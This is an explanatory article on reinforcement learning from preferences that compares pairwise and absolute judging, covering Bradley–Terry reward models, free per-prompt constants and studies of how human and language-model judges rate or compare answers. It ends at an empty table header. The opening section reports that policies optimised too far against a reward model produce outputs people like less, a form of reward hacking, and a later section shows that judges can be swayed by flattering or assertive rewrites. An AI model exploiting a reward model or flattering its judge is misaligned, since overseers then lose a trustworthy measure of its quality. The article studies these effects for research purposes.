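# Pairwise Comparison versus Absolute Scoring in Reinforcement Learning from Preferences

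## How models are trained on preferences

Reinforcement learning from preferences trains an AI model, usually a language model, on judgements of its own outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success but people can recognise a good result, such as a faithful summary, a helpful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. A judge can either score each answer or pick the better of two. InstructGPT and its forerunners learned from comparisons, although these carry less information than scores.

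### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It answers a prompt by sampling from a probability distribution over possible answers to that prompt, and training changes those probabilities.

In each round of training, the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, a judge evaluates them, and an update changes the policy's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. How much the update changes an answer's likelihood, and in which direction, depends on a number called the *advantage*. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as a measure of how good an answer is relative to the average. The update therefore involves a kind of comparison even when the judge gives absolute scores.

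Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ruled out using human feedback directly as the reward because it would be too expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people judge a sample of the outputs, and a *reward model* learns to predict those judgements and then supplies the training signal. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

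The drawback is that the policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score, which only approximates the *true reward*, the quantity the designers want to increase. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. They trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, each optimised to a different degree against the same reward model, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and at the highest levels of optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

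This is one reason for the *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty reduces an answer's reward if the policy makes that answer much more likely than the reference does, and the designers choose a coefficient that scales the reduction. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable. Lambert reports that many developers who adapted RLHF code to train reasoning models, on problems where a program can check the answer, have turned the penalty off.

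### Rating and comparing

In one of the posts that Stiennon and colleagues used, a 20-year-old wants tips for a first date, a bicycle ride to the beach. In one model's summary, he asks what to bring on a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous.

In *absolute* or pointwise scoring, a judge reads each summary alone and might give the first 7 out of 10 and the second 8. In *comparative* or pairwise judging, the judge reads the two side by side and picks one. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, makes the same distinction and adds that scores can always be used to work out which summary wins. The original scores can't be recovered from the choice alone.

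Ratings provide more information than comparisons, but they also demand more of the judge. To be reliable, they need a scale that stays the same across summaries, over time, and between judges. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a paper on training models that reason about images and text, notes that a model scoring answers one at a time may also apply a slightly different standard on each call. A judge who sees two summaries together doesn't need a stable scale to choose between them.

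The standard RLHF reward model combines pairwise comparison with individual scoring. People compare answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to predict which of two answers they would choose. It gives each answer a separate score, but its prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Nothing in this training makes the scores absolute, since adding 100 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves. Before reinforcement learning, they shifted all the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0. This fixes only the average across prompts. Because people never compared answers to different prompts, the data would fit just as well if the scores for one prompt were 5 points too high and those for another 5 points too low.

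Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons but used both comparisons and ratings for evaluation. They reported their main result as a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that a policy wins against a stated opponent. People preferred their largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, after a correction for length. People also rated summaries on a seven-point scale, and the largest model earned full marks for 45% of its summaries, against 23% for the human-written ones. A reader could not tell from the win rate alone how often either set of summaries earned full marks.

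### Order, differences and level

A set of scores contains three separable amounts of information. Take three summaries of the beach post with scores of 2, 7 and 8.

The *order* is the ranking of the summaries, with the third best and the first worst. The *differences* are the gaps between their scores, 5 points between the first two and 1 point between the last two. The *level* is how good each summary is on a fixed scale, so an 8 means a good summary regardless of the others.

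Changing the scores shows how order, differences and level are distinct. Squaring 2, 7 and 8 gives 4, 49 and 64, which keeps the order but changes the differences. The first gap was five times the second and is now three times as large. Any increasing transformation, meaning a rule that always gives a higher result for a higher score, preserves the order but can change the differences. Adding 10 points to the original score of every summary of this post gives 12, 17 and 18. The gaps are still 5 and 1, but the level is lost because a 12 has no meaning on a ten-point scale.

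| | What it records | In the scores 2, 7, 8 | After any increasing transformation | After adding a constant per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Which answer is better | Third, second, first | Survives | Survives |
| Differences | By how much | Gaps of 5 and 1 | Lost | Survive |
| Level | How good each answer is on a fixed scale | One poor summary, two good ones | Lost | Lost |

The constant can differ between prompts. If it is 10 for the beach post and 0 for the next post, a mediocre summary of the first outscores an excellent summary of the second, though the order and differences among summaries of each post stay the same. The scores therefore can't be used to compare answers across prompts. They also can't show whether an answer is good enough to use, because two summaries that deserve 1 and 2 have the same order and difference as two that deserve 7 and 8.

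Multiplying every score by ten preserves the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but makes each gap ten times larger. This matters when training uses a KL penalty of fixed strength, because the larger reward outweighs the penalty more easily. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, therefore standardised its reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to keep the scale consistent across training runs.

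### What each step needs

A person or a program judges some answers, and a reward model turns the judgements into numbers. Each update uses those numbers to change the probabilities the policy assigns to answers, and after many updates the policy settles. This section explains which of the three amounts of information each step uses.

If the update discards the absolute level of the scores, the judges' effort to keep a ten-point scale consistent does not help at that step. It is worse when a step uses a quantity the judges never supplied, because the step then depends on whatever value the reward model happened to produce.

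*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats this question in general terms. Several different reward functions will usually fit the same data equally well, even if the data are unlimited. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same result in their intended use. Designers can check this by listing the changes to the reward that would not affect the data, and confirming that none of them would affect the result in that use. The table above is a small version of such a list.

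Skalse and colleagues also show that noisy comparisons can carry more information than perfect ones. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the answers, because the better one wins every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better. But if a judge errs more often when two answers are close, the frequency of the errors also shows how close they are. The researchers caution that this depends heavily on the errors following one particular mathematical pattern and on having enough data to measure their frequency exactly. Human judges do not err in that pattern or provide that much data.

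### From handwriting samples to language models

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that one observer, shown the same pair on different occasions, does not always give the same judgment. Thurstone used the proportion of judgments each way to estimate how far apart the specimens were on a scale. The scale's zero was arbitrary, so one specimen served as the origin. A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised a similar model to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it now bears their names (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*). The *Bradley–Terry model* makes the probability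 that one item beats another depend on the difference between their scores. The Elo ratings used in chess are closely related.

Researchers began using comparisons in reinforcement learning around 2011, on small problems with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and about an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward to these choices. Like Thurstone, they found that the data didn't fix the scale's zero point, so they normalised the reward to a mean of zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied the method to text in 2019, with people choosing the best of four continuations. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues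 asked people to rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields many pairs from one reading of the prompt, including 36 pairs when there are nine answers.

More recent methods compare answers when computing the policy update rather than when collecting the data. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question, scores them all, and computes each answer's advantage from its score relative to the group. The scores may still come from a judge that looks at one answer at a time. Some work from 2026 makes the judging relative as well. *Prioritizing the Best* has a judge rank all the correct answers to a prompt together. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains agents that repair software. A program first tests whether each attempt works, and the policy itself then compares pairs of attempts that both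 passed or both failed. These preferences can reorder attempts within each class, but the rewards still separate working code from broken code according to the test results.

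## How the Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores

Comparisons produce a list of winners and losers, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the policy samples. The Bradley–Terry model links the two. It gives each answer *a* to a prompt a score r(a), and sets the probability that a judge chooses *a* over another answer *b* to

P(a chosen over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

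The *logistic function* σ turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. Suppose the fuller summary of the beach post scores 2 and the plainer one scores 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) = 0.731, so the model predicts that people will choose the fuller summary about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

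Training works backwards, from choices to scores. The reward model scores both answers in a comparison, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the fuller summary and 1.31 if they chose the plainer one. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward models trained on pairs.

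The derivative of the loss shows that the gap between two scores depends on how often people choose each summary. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by equal amounts, in proportion to the probability the reward model gave the opposite result. When the gap is 1, the model gives the fuller summary a 0.731 probability of being chosen. If 731 of 1,000 people choose it, each of their choices widens the gap with strength 0.269, and each of the other 269 choices narrows it with strength 0.731. The totals are equal, so the gap stays at 1.

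### A free constant for every prompt

Let f(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt x, and add it to the score of every answer to that prompt. The gap between two answers becomes

[r(a) + f(x)] − [r(b) + f(x)] = r(a) − r(b).

The constant cancels because both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt. Every predicted probability and every term in the loss stays the same, whatever f is and however many comparisons there are. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It calls two reward functions *equivalent* if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

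This problem also arises in sports statistics, in a milder form. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the data determine players' scores up to one shared constant, as long as a chain of matches connects all the players. If a league splits into two groups that never meet, each group has its own constant. In same-prompt data, the responses to each prompt form a separate group, so the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model leave about 33,000 free constants.

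Designers can set these constants by convention. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that normalised rewards to average zero for each prompt. But this normalisation adds no information about quality. If the policy answers easy prompts well and hard prompts badly, its rewards still average zero on both.

### Where the randomness comes from

The logistic function follows from a particular assumption about how judges err, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer has a fixed true value r. A judge perceives that value plus an error ε and chooses whichever answer seems better, so *a* beats *b* when r(a) + ε(a) is larger than r(b) + ε(b). Sun and colleagues treat the error as a bias that differs from one annotator to the next, whereas Thurstone's errors varied between occasions for a single observer.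 The mathematics is the same in both cases, and the function depends on how the errors are distributed.

Suppose the errors are independent and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability that ε is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)). For each answer, define a waiting time T = e^(−(r + ε)). The answer that seems better has the shorter waiting time. Substituting the Gumbel formula gives

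P(T > s) = exp(−s · e^r),

which describes an alarm that goes off at random at an average rate of e^r. The judge's choice is then a race between two alarms, and each alarm's chance of going off first is its share of the total rate:

P(a chosen over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

For scores of 2 and 1, the rates are 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 / 10.11 is again 0.731.

Gaussian errors lead to Thurstone's model instead. The difference between two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, so the probability of choosing *a* over *b* is Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The table below uses the value of s that makes the two models agree at a score gap of 1.

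| Score gap | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models barely differ for close pairs, where it would take a great many judgements to tell them apart. They diverge when one answer nearly always wins. If people choose *a* 99.3% of the time, the gap is 5 under Bradley–Terry but only about 4 under Thurstone, though both models put the answers in the same order. The data therefore support the order more firmly than the relative sizes of the gaps, which depend partly on an assumption about errors that nobody has checked for each judge. Sun and colleagues say the logistic form is preferred because it fits the data better and is mathematically convenient.

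*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) relaxes the assumption by having the reward model learn a distribution over a set of ratings for each answer. Bradley–Terry is the special case of its framework in which every answer's quality follows a Gumbel distribution of the same fixed shape. A learned distribution can have two peaks, which suits an answer that some judges like and others dislike.

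### What a gap between scores measures

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap gives

r(a) − r(b) = log [ P / (1 − P) ],

where P is the probability that a judge chooses *a*. The gap is the *log odds* of the choice. Each additional point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

Log odds measure how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If two summaries differ only by a typo and 99 people in 100 choose the clean one, the score gap is 4.6, although hardly anyone would mind getting the other. If 60 people in 100 choose the first of two pieces of advice on whether to leave a marriage, the gap is only 0.4, even if people on both sides feel strongly.

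Bradley–Terry scores show more than the order of people's preferences, because they distinguish an answer chosen 99% of the time from one chosen 60% of the time, but they don't measure how strongly people prefer it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) criticises earlier methods for trying to use this intensity while inferring it from a reward model trained only on choices. The paper's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to get one answer instead of the other.

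Small gaps are ambiguous too. A near-even split might mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few judges noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives this a simple form:

log odds = default + attention × true difference.

The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format, and attention measures how easily the judge can detect the difference between the answers. If one summary invents a detail and the judges don't check the original post, attention is close to zero and their choices split almost evenly, however serious the invention. Even with no default, repeating the comparison lets us estimate only the product of attention and the true difference, so a weak judge looking at a large difference can produce the same choices as a careful judge looking at a small one.

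Xing measured the problem in an existing experiment where the true differences were known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Participants' sensitivity to the same difference in angle varied sixfold. A single choice, which can carry at most 1 bit of information, carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response times carried more information about the size of the difference, 0.035 bits per choice, because people took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, but annotation platforms usually record response times, so researchers could look for the same pattern in preference data.

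The model also requires the gaps between scores to add up, because it gives each answer only one score. If people choose *a* over *b* 60% of the time and *b* over *c* 70% of the time, adding the log odds gives a predicted 78% for *a* over *c*. Fang and colleagues express this restriction by counting free numbers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair could have any choice probability, but the model describes all 45 with nine free numbers. It therefore can't represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

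Uneven attention can break the sum even when the choices don't form a circle, and the model can then rank the options in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Judges choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to spot. The majority is right about every pair, but with 100 comparisons of each, A wins 120 times in total and B wins 128 times. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins, so it puts B first.

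Xing also looked for this kind of misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the pattern of wins differed from what any single score per model could produce, by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, about 0.003 bits per vote. The votes come from many people and cover many prompts, and combining them can also cause this kind of misfit, so the result isn't specific evidence of uneven attention.

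### Learning from answers that meet only once

Chatbot Arena suits the classical Bradley–Terry model because it compares the same language models repeatedly. Sun and colleagues cite a study of the site with more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating a separate score for each. In reward modelling, N answers typically come with only N/2 comparisons, so each answer is compared only once.

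Fitting a separate score to each competitor wouldn't work with such data. The loss for a single pair keeps falling as the winner's score rises and the loser's falls, so the best fit sends the winner's score to plus infinity and the loser's to minus infinity. Fang and colleagues cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957. Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Two competitors who meet only once can't satisfy this condition, because only one of them has won.

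Reward models avoid the problem by computing scores from features of the text. A reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. The same parameters score every answer, so training on a judgement about the beach post also changes the scores of summaries of other posts.

Suppose a model uses a single feature, scoring a summary w if it mentions why the post's author is asking for advice and 0 if it doesn't. Annotators compare one summary of each kind for each of 1,000 posts, and choose the one with the reason in 731 cases. The loss is lowest when σ(w) = 0.731, so w is 1. Annotators judged each pair only once, but the gap of 1 still reflects how often they chose the summary with the reason across all the pairs. The model can also score a summary it has never seen. In 1973, Springall made the score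 a weighted sum of many features. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function.

Sun and colleagues studied neural networks that take a fixed numerical representation of the text as input. They proved that, under two assumptions, the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, and the score gaps approach the true gaps across most of the representation space. The assumptions are that the true reward varies smoothly with the representation and that annotators rarely compare answers of very different quality. The second assumption matters because such comparisons have choice probabilities near 0 or 1, where a tiny error in the probability corresponds to a large error in the score gap.

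Pooling also changes what a gap means. In the single-feature example, a gap of 1 could arise because the reason mildly improves every summary, or because it is decisive for some posts and irrelevant for others. The network would need further features to separate the two. Pooling doesn't remove the prompt constants either. A trained network assigns a particular constant to each prompt, but this comes from its architecture and training, and no same-prompt comparison can test whether it is right.

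### Order as the training target

If the sizes of the gaps depend on such assumptions, a reward model might not need to learn them. Sun and colleagues argue that it needs only to be *order-consistent*, which means ranking any two answers the same way as the true reward. Such a model's scores are an increasing transformation of the true reward. The Bradley–Terry loss sets a harder target, because the scores must also give the right choice probabilities.

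The definition covers answers to different prompts as well as answers to the same one, so it requires more than same-prompt data can guarantee. A correct ranking of the answers to a single prompt is enough to pick the best of them.

The true reward cannot be observed, so in practice the goal is to agree with the annotators. Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that almost always agrees with accurate annotators will mostly match the true order. But even if annotators have an error rate of only about 0.5% on nearly every pair, the formula in the proof guarantees the right order for at most 96% of pairs. The error rates in the researchers' simulations ran from 5% to 38%.

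They propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative to Bradley–Terry. It splits each comparison into two training examples, labelling the chosen answer a winner and the other a loser. The classifier learns to predict from one answer alone whether it is a winner, which amounts to estimating how often that answer beats a typical opponent. The log odds of this prediction serve as the reward. The labels don't record which opponent an answer faced, so a good answer that lost to an excellent one gets the same label as a bad answer that lost to a mediocre one. The classifier also can't recover how good the answers are in absolute terms, because every comparison contributes one winner and one loser, so half of the answers to each prompt are labelled winners however good or bad they all are.

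The advantage is simplicity, because any standard classification software will work. Sun and colleagues compared two versions, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, with a Bradley–Terry neural network. They did more than 12,000 runs with six base language models and two prompt datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators and as the source of the "true" reward. To test a learned reward model, they had a language model write 500 answers to each prompt, kept the answer with the highest learned score, and measured how much its true reward improved.

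The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. The simulated annotators made errors according to the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so a wrong assumption about errors can't explain why the model did worse.

These results support order consistency for choosing the best of many answers, a task where only the order of the scores matters. Sun and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning a language model for each of 12,000 setups would have taken too much computation. A policy update may also use the sizes of the gaps between scores, so the classifier's success here doesn't establish how well it would work as a training signal.

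They also tried comparing answers to different prompts, which both methods allow. Two answers from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and training on these pairs gave better reward models in the main experiments. The benefit was largest when the researchers paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, where same-prompt comparisons often produced reward models that did not help at all. It shrank when they paired the best answer with the worst.

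Comparisons across prompts could in principle also fix the constants between prompts, because they put the scores for different prompts on one scale. But a person may find it hard to say whether a summary of the beach post is better than a reply about tax law. The simulated annotator compared two scores from an existing reward model, and those scores are comparable across prompts only if something in that model's training made them so.

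## Whether comparing or rating gives the better training signal

The loss that trains a reward model and the task given to its judges are separate choices. A developer with scores can train on the differences between them, and a developer with comparisons can train a model that scores each answer alone, as Bradley–Terry training does. This raises two questions: which loss produces a better reward model from the same data, and whether judges make fewer mistakes when comparing answers or when rating them.

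### Fitting scores or fitting differences

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, take up the choice of loss. Their data are numerical scores for several answers to each prompt, and they compare two ways of fitting a reward model f to the scores y:

value regression: minimise the average of [f(a) − y(a)]² over all answers

difference regression: minimise the average of [(f(a) − f(b)) − (y(a) − y(b))]² over all pairs of answers to the same prompt

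If three summaries of the beach post have scores of 2, 7 and 8, and a model predicts 12, 17 and 18, every prediction is 10 points too high. The value-regression loss is 100, but the difference-regression loss is 0 because the differences between predictions are correct. In general, difference regression is the same as subtracting the model's average error on each prompt from the individual errors and squaring the results. It therefore takes no more computation than value regression, however many pairs there are.

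Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward is the sum of two parts. The model can learn the first part, which depends on the answer. The second part depends only on the prompt and can take any value, like the free constants in a Bradley–Terry model. It might arise because judges are harsher on some topics than others.

A small example shows the damage that the prompt-only part can do. Take a reward model with one adjustable number, w, which gives a plain summary a score of w and a summary that includes the author's reason for asking a score of 2w. The right value of w is 1, so the fuller summary is better by 1 point. A harsh judge then takes 3 points off every summary of this post, which leaves scores of −2 and −1. If only 2% of the summaries include the reason, value regression sets w to about −1.9 and ranks the fuller summary below the plain one. The gap in the data is still 1, so difference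 regression gets w right. (A constant shared by all prompts would absorb the deduction if it were the same everywhere, but judges may be harsher on some posts than on others.)

Without the harsh judge, value regression works better. It can estimate w from any summary, because a plain one scores exactly w. Two plain summaries have a gap of zero whatever w is, so difference regression can estimate w only from pairs with one summary of each kind. At a rate of 2%, only about 1 pair in 25 is mixed in this way, so noise in those few scores has a large effect on the estimate.

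The upper bounds that Lee and colleagues prove on the error in the predicted gaps follow this pattern. When the model comes from a finite list of candidate functions, the bound for value regression includes a term, absent from the bound for difference regression, for how badly the best candidate fits the whole reward, including the prompt-only part. More data does not shrink this term. Both bounds also include a term that grows with the size of the rewards. It shrinks with the total number of scored answers under difference regression but only with the number of prompts under value regression, so extra answers to the same prompt help difference regression more. Because the actual error may be smaller than an upper bound, Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression still chooses some worse answers while difference regression almost certainly finds the best ones, given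 enough prompts.

When the score is a weighted sum of features, neither method has the better bound in every case. Difference regression still removes the bias from the prompt-only part, but its variance depends on how much the answers to a single prompt differ in the features that matter. As such differences get rarer, its bound can become arbitrarily worse than that of value regression.

In simulations with 200 prompts and eight answers each, Lee and colleagues varied the size of the prompt-only part and how often the data included an answer with the less common value of the decisive feature. They measured *regret*, the true reward lost by taking the answer the model scores highest instead of the best one. The true rewards had a typical size of 1. With 2% uncommon answers and no prompt-only part, value regression had less regret by only 0.004. Difference regression had less regret by 0.019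 with a moderate prompt-only part and by 0.249 with the largest one. Value regression had much less regret, by 0.57 to 0.84, only when the uncommon answers never appeared. So in this setup, difference regression risked only a small loss and could reduce regret much more, provided the data contained at least a few contrasts in the decisive feature.

They then tried both methods on language-model data. They collected 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with three existing reward models, and fitted a simple linear scorer to the scores on 800 of the prompts. On the other 200, difference regression had significantly less regret under all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512 answers per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. People rarely annotate that many answers per prompt, so the result applies mainly to data scored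 by a program or another model. A third experiment used the learned rewards to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. With one type of model, the search solved 16 problems using rewards trained on pairs and 15 using the other method. With another type, it solved 13 and 10. These differences are too small to mean much.

Earlier results were also mixed. Christiano and colleagues (2017) compared learning from preferences with regression on the clips' actual returns in Atari games, and neither consistently led to better play. Lee and colleagues also cite ranking experiments by Pahikkala and colleagues (2013), in which the better method depended on how the model measured similarity between examples. Guan and colleagues (2025) found pairwise comparisons better for mathematical reasoning, as did Cao and colleagues (2026) for ordering recordings by speech quality. A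 trade-off between bias and variance would produce such disagreement, although nobody has measured the prompt-only part in those datasets. The theory covers squared errors on numerical differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether it extends to the logistic loss that most reward models use.

### People who rated and compared the same answers

The simulations take the scores as given. Finding out how the judging task affects the data requires the same people to judge the same answers both ways, as they did for Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators read a prompt with two answers, rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs.

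The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. This probably overstates how closely ratings made separately would match the preferences, because the annotators saw both answers while rating and could keep the two ratings consistent with each other.

People's raw preferences agreed poorly, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart and another 22% where the average showed no preference. Agreement rose to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. But removing the pairs people found hardest to separate would raise agreement on almost any task, so the higher figure isn't evidence that comparing is more reliable.

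Wang and colleagues also trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of data and tested whether they scored the better answer higher in each of RewardBench's 2,985 answer pairs.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Preferences, direction only (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with strength subtracted from the score gap | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with the loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
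| Helpfulness ratings (regression) | 93.0% |
| Ratings first, then preferences multiplied by strength | 93.7% |

Training on ratings scored 1.5 points higher than training only on which answer people preferred. Most of that lead disappeared when the loss counted a "much better" judgement three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. Information about the size of the difference therefore seems to matter more than whether people gave it as a rating or a comparison. The test only measures whether a model picks the better of two answers, so it doesn't capture what ratings add about how good each answer is on its own. Wang and colleagues note that regression scores stay close to the 0-to-4 scale and keep its meaning, while the scores from their best Bradley–Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7.

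Training on both kinds of data gave the best result in the table. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found a similar benefit. They gave one language model two output layers, one trained on comparisons and the other on ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They then optimised a policy on prompts from a different source and checked its answers with a larger reward model in place of people. Using the comparison score alone worked better when the model had also learned to predict ratings. When they trained the two models separately and averaged their scores, the weaker rating model could make the result worse than using comparisons alone. Their ratings covered several qualities, so part of the benefit may come from asking more questions about each answer rather than from using a fixed scale.

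### Reversing the order

A judge who compares two answers has to read one first, and the order may bias the choice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. The ratings also favoured the second answer, by 5.4 points, so either the position affected both kinds of judgement or the second answers were slightly better.

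Language models used as judges can be far more sensitive to position. *Think Before You Score* tested three models on pairs of edited images, showing each pair in both orders. A judge is inconsistent on a pair if it chooses a different image when the order changes.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |

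Random verdicts would make 50% of pairs inconsistent, and Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse. The averages don't fully show the problem, because each inconsistent pair contributes one right verdict and one wrong one. Without those pairs, accuracy is about 53% for Qwen3.5-9B and 71% for each of the other two models. On consistent pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B, but it was consistent much more often.

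Judging each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts removes the systematic advantage of a position, but it requires twice as many judgments. It also doesn't show which answer is better when the judge has no preference between them. Scoring answers one at a time avoids position bias entirely, since the judge never sees two answers together.

Comparisons can also contradict one another across pairs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models compare sets of three answers, varying the order to reduce position effects. The smaller model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% of cases, and the larger one did so in 7.6%. When the models ranked three answers together, replacing the third answer reversed the ranking of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. Scoring each answer separately avoids both problems because an answer's score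 doesn't depend on the other answers, though the scores can still be wrong.

### Attractive but irrelevant features

In their main experiment, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether style could change a judge's verdict. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts with answers from several language models, and recorded which answer each of four open-weight judges preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts and any errors unchanged. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. The figures were similar for all three styles and for judges with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

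A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never reverse a verdict, so a low rate of reversals isn't enough to show that a judge is good. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a known right answer. Each prompt set three formatting rules that a program could check, and the judges had to prefer an answer that followed all three to one that broke some of them. Both methods usually identified the better answer when the two were written in the same style. When the worse answer was rewritten to sound assertive, the accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed, but direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules.

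Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the kind of pair. They used 1,131 human judgements of ordinary MT-Bench answers and 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other only looks good. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human judgements.

| Judge | Adversarial, rating | Adversarial, comparing | Ordinary, rating | Ordinary, comparing |
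|---|---|---|---|---|
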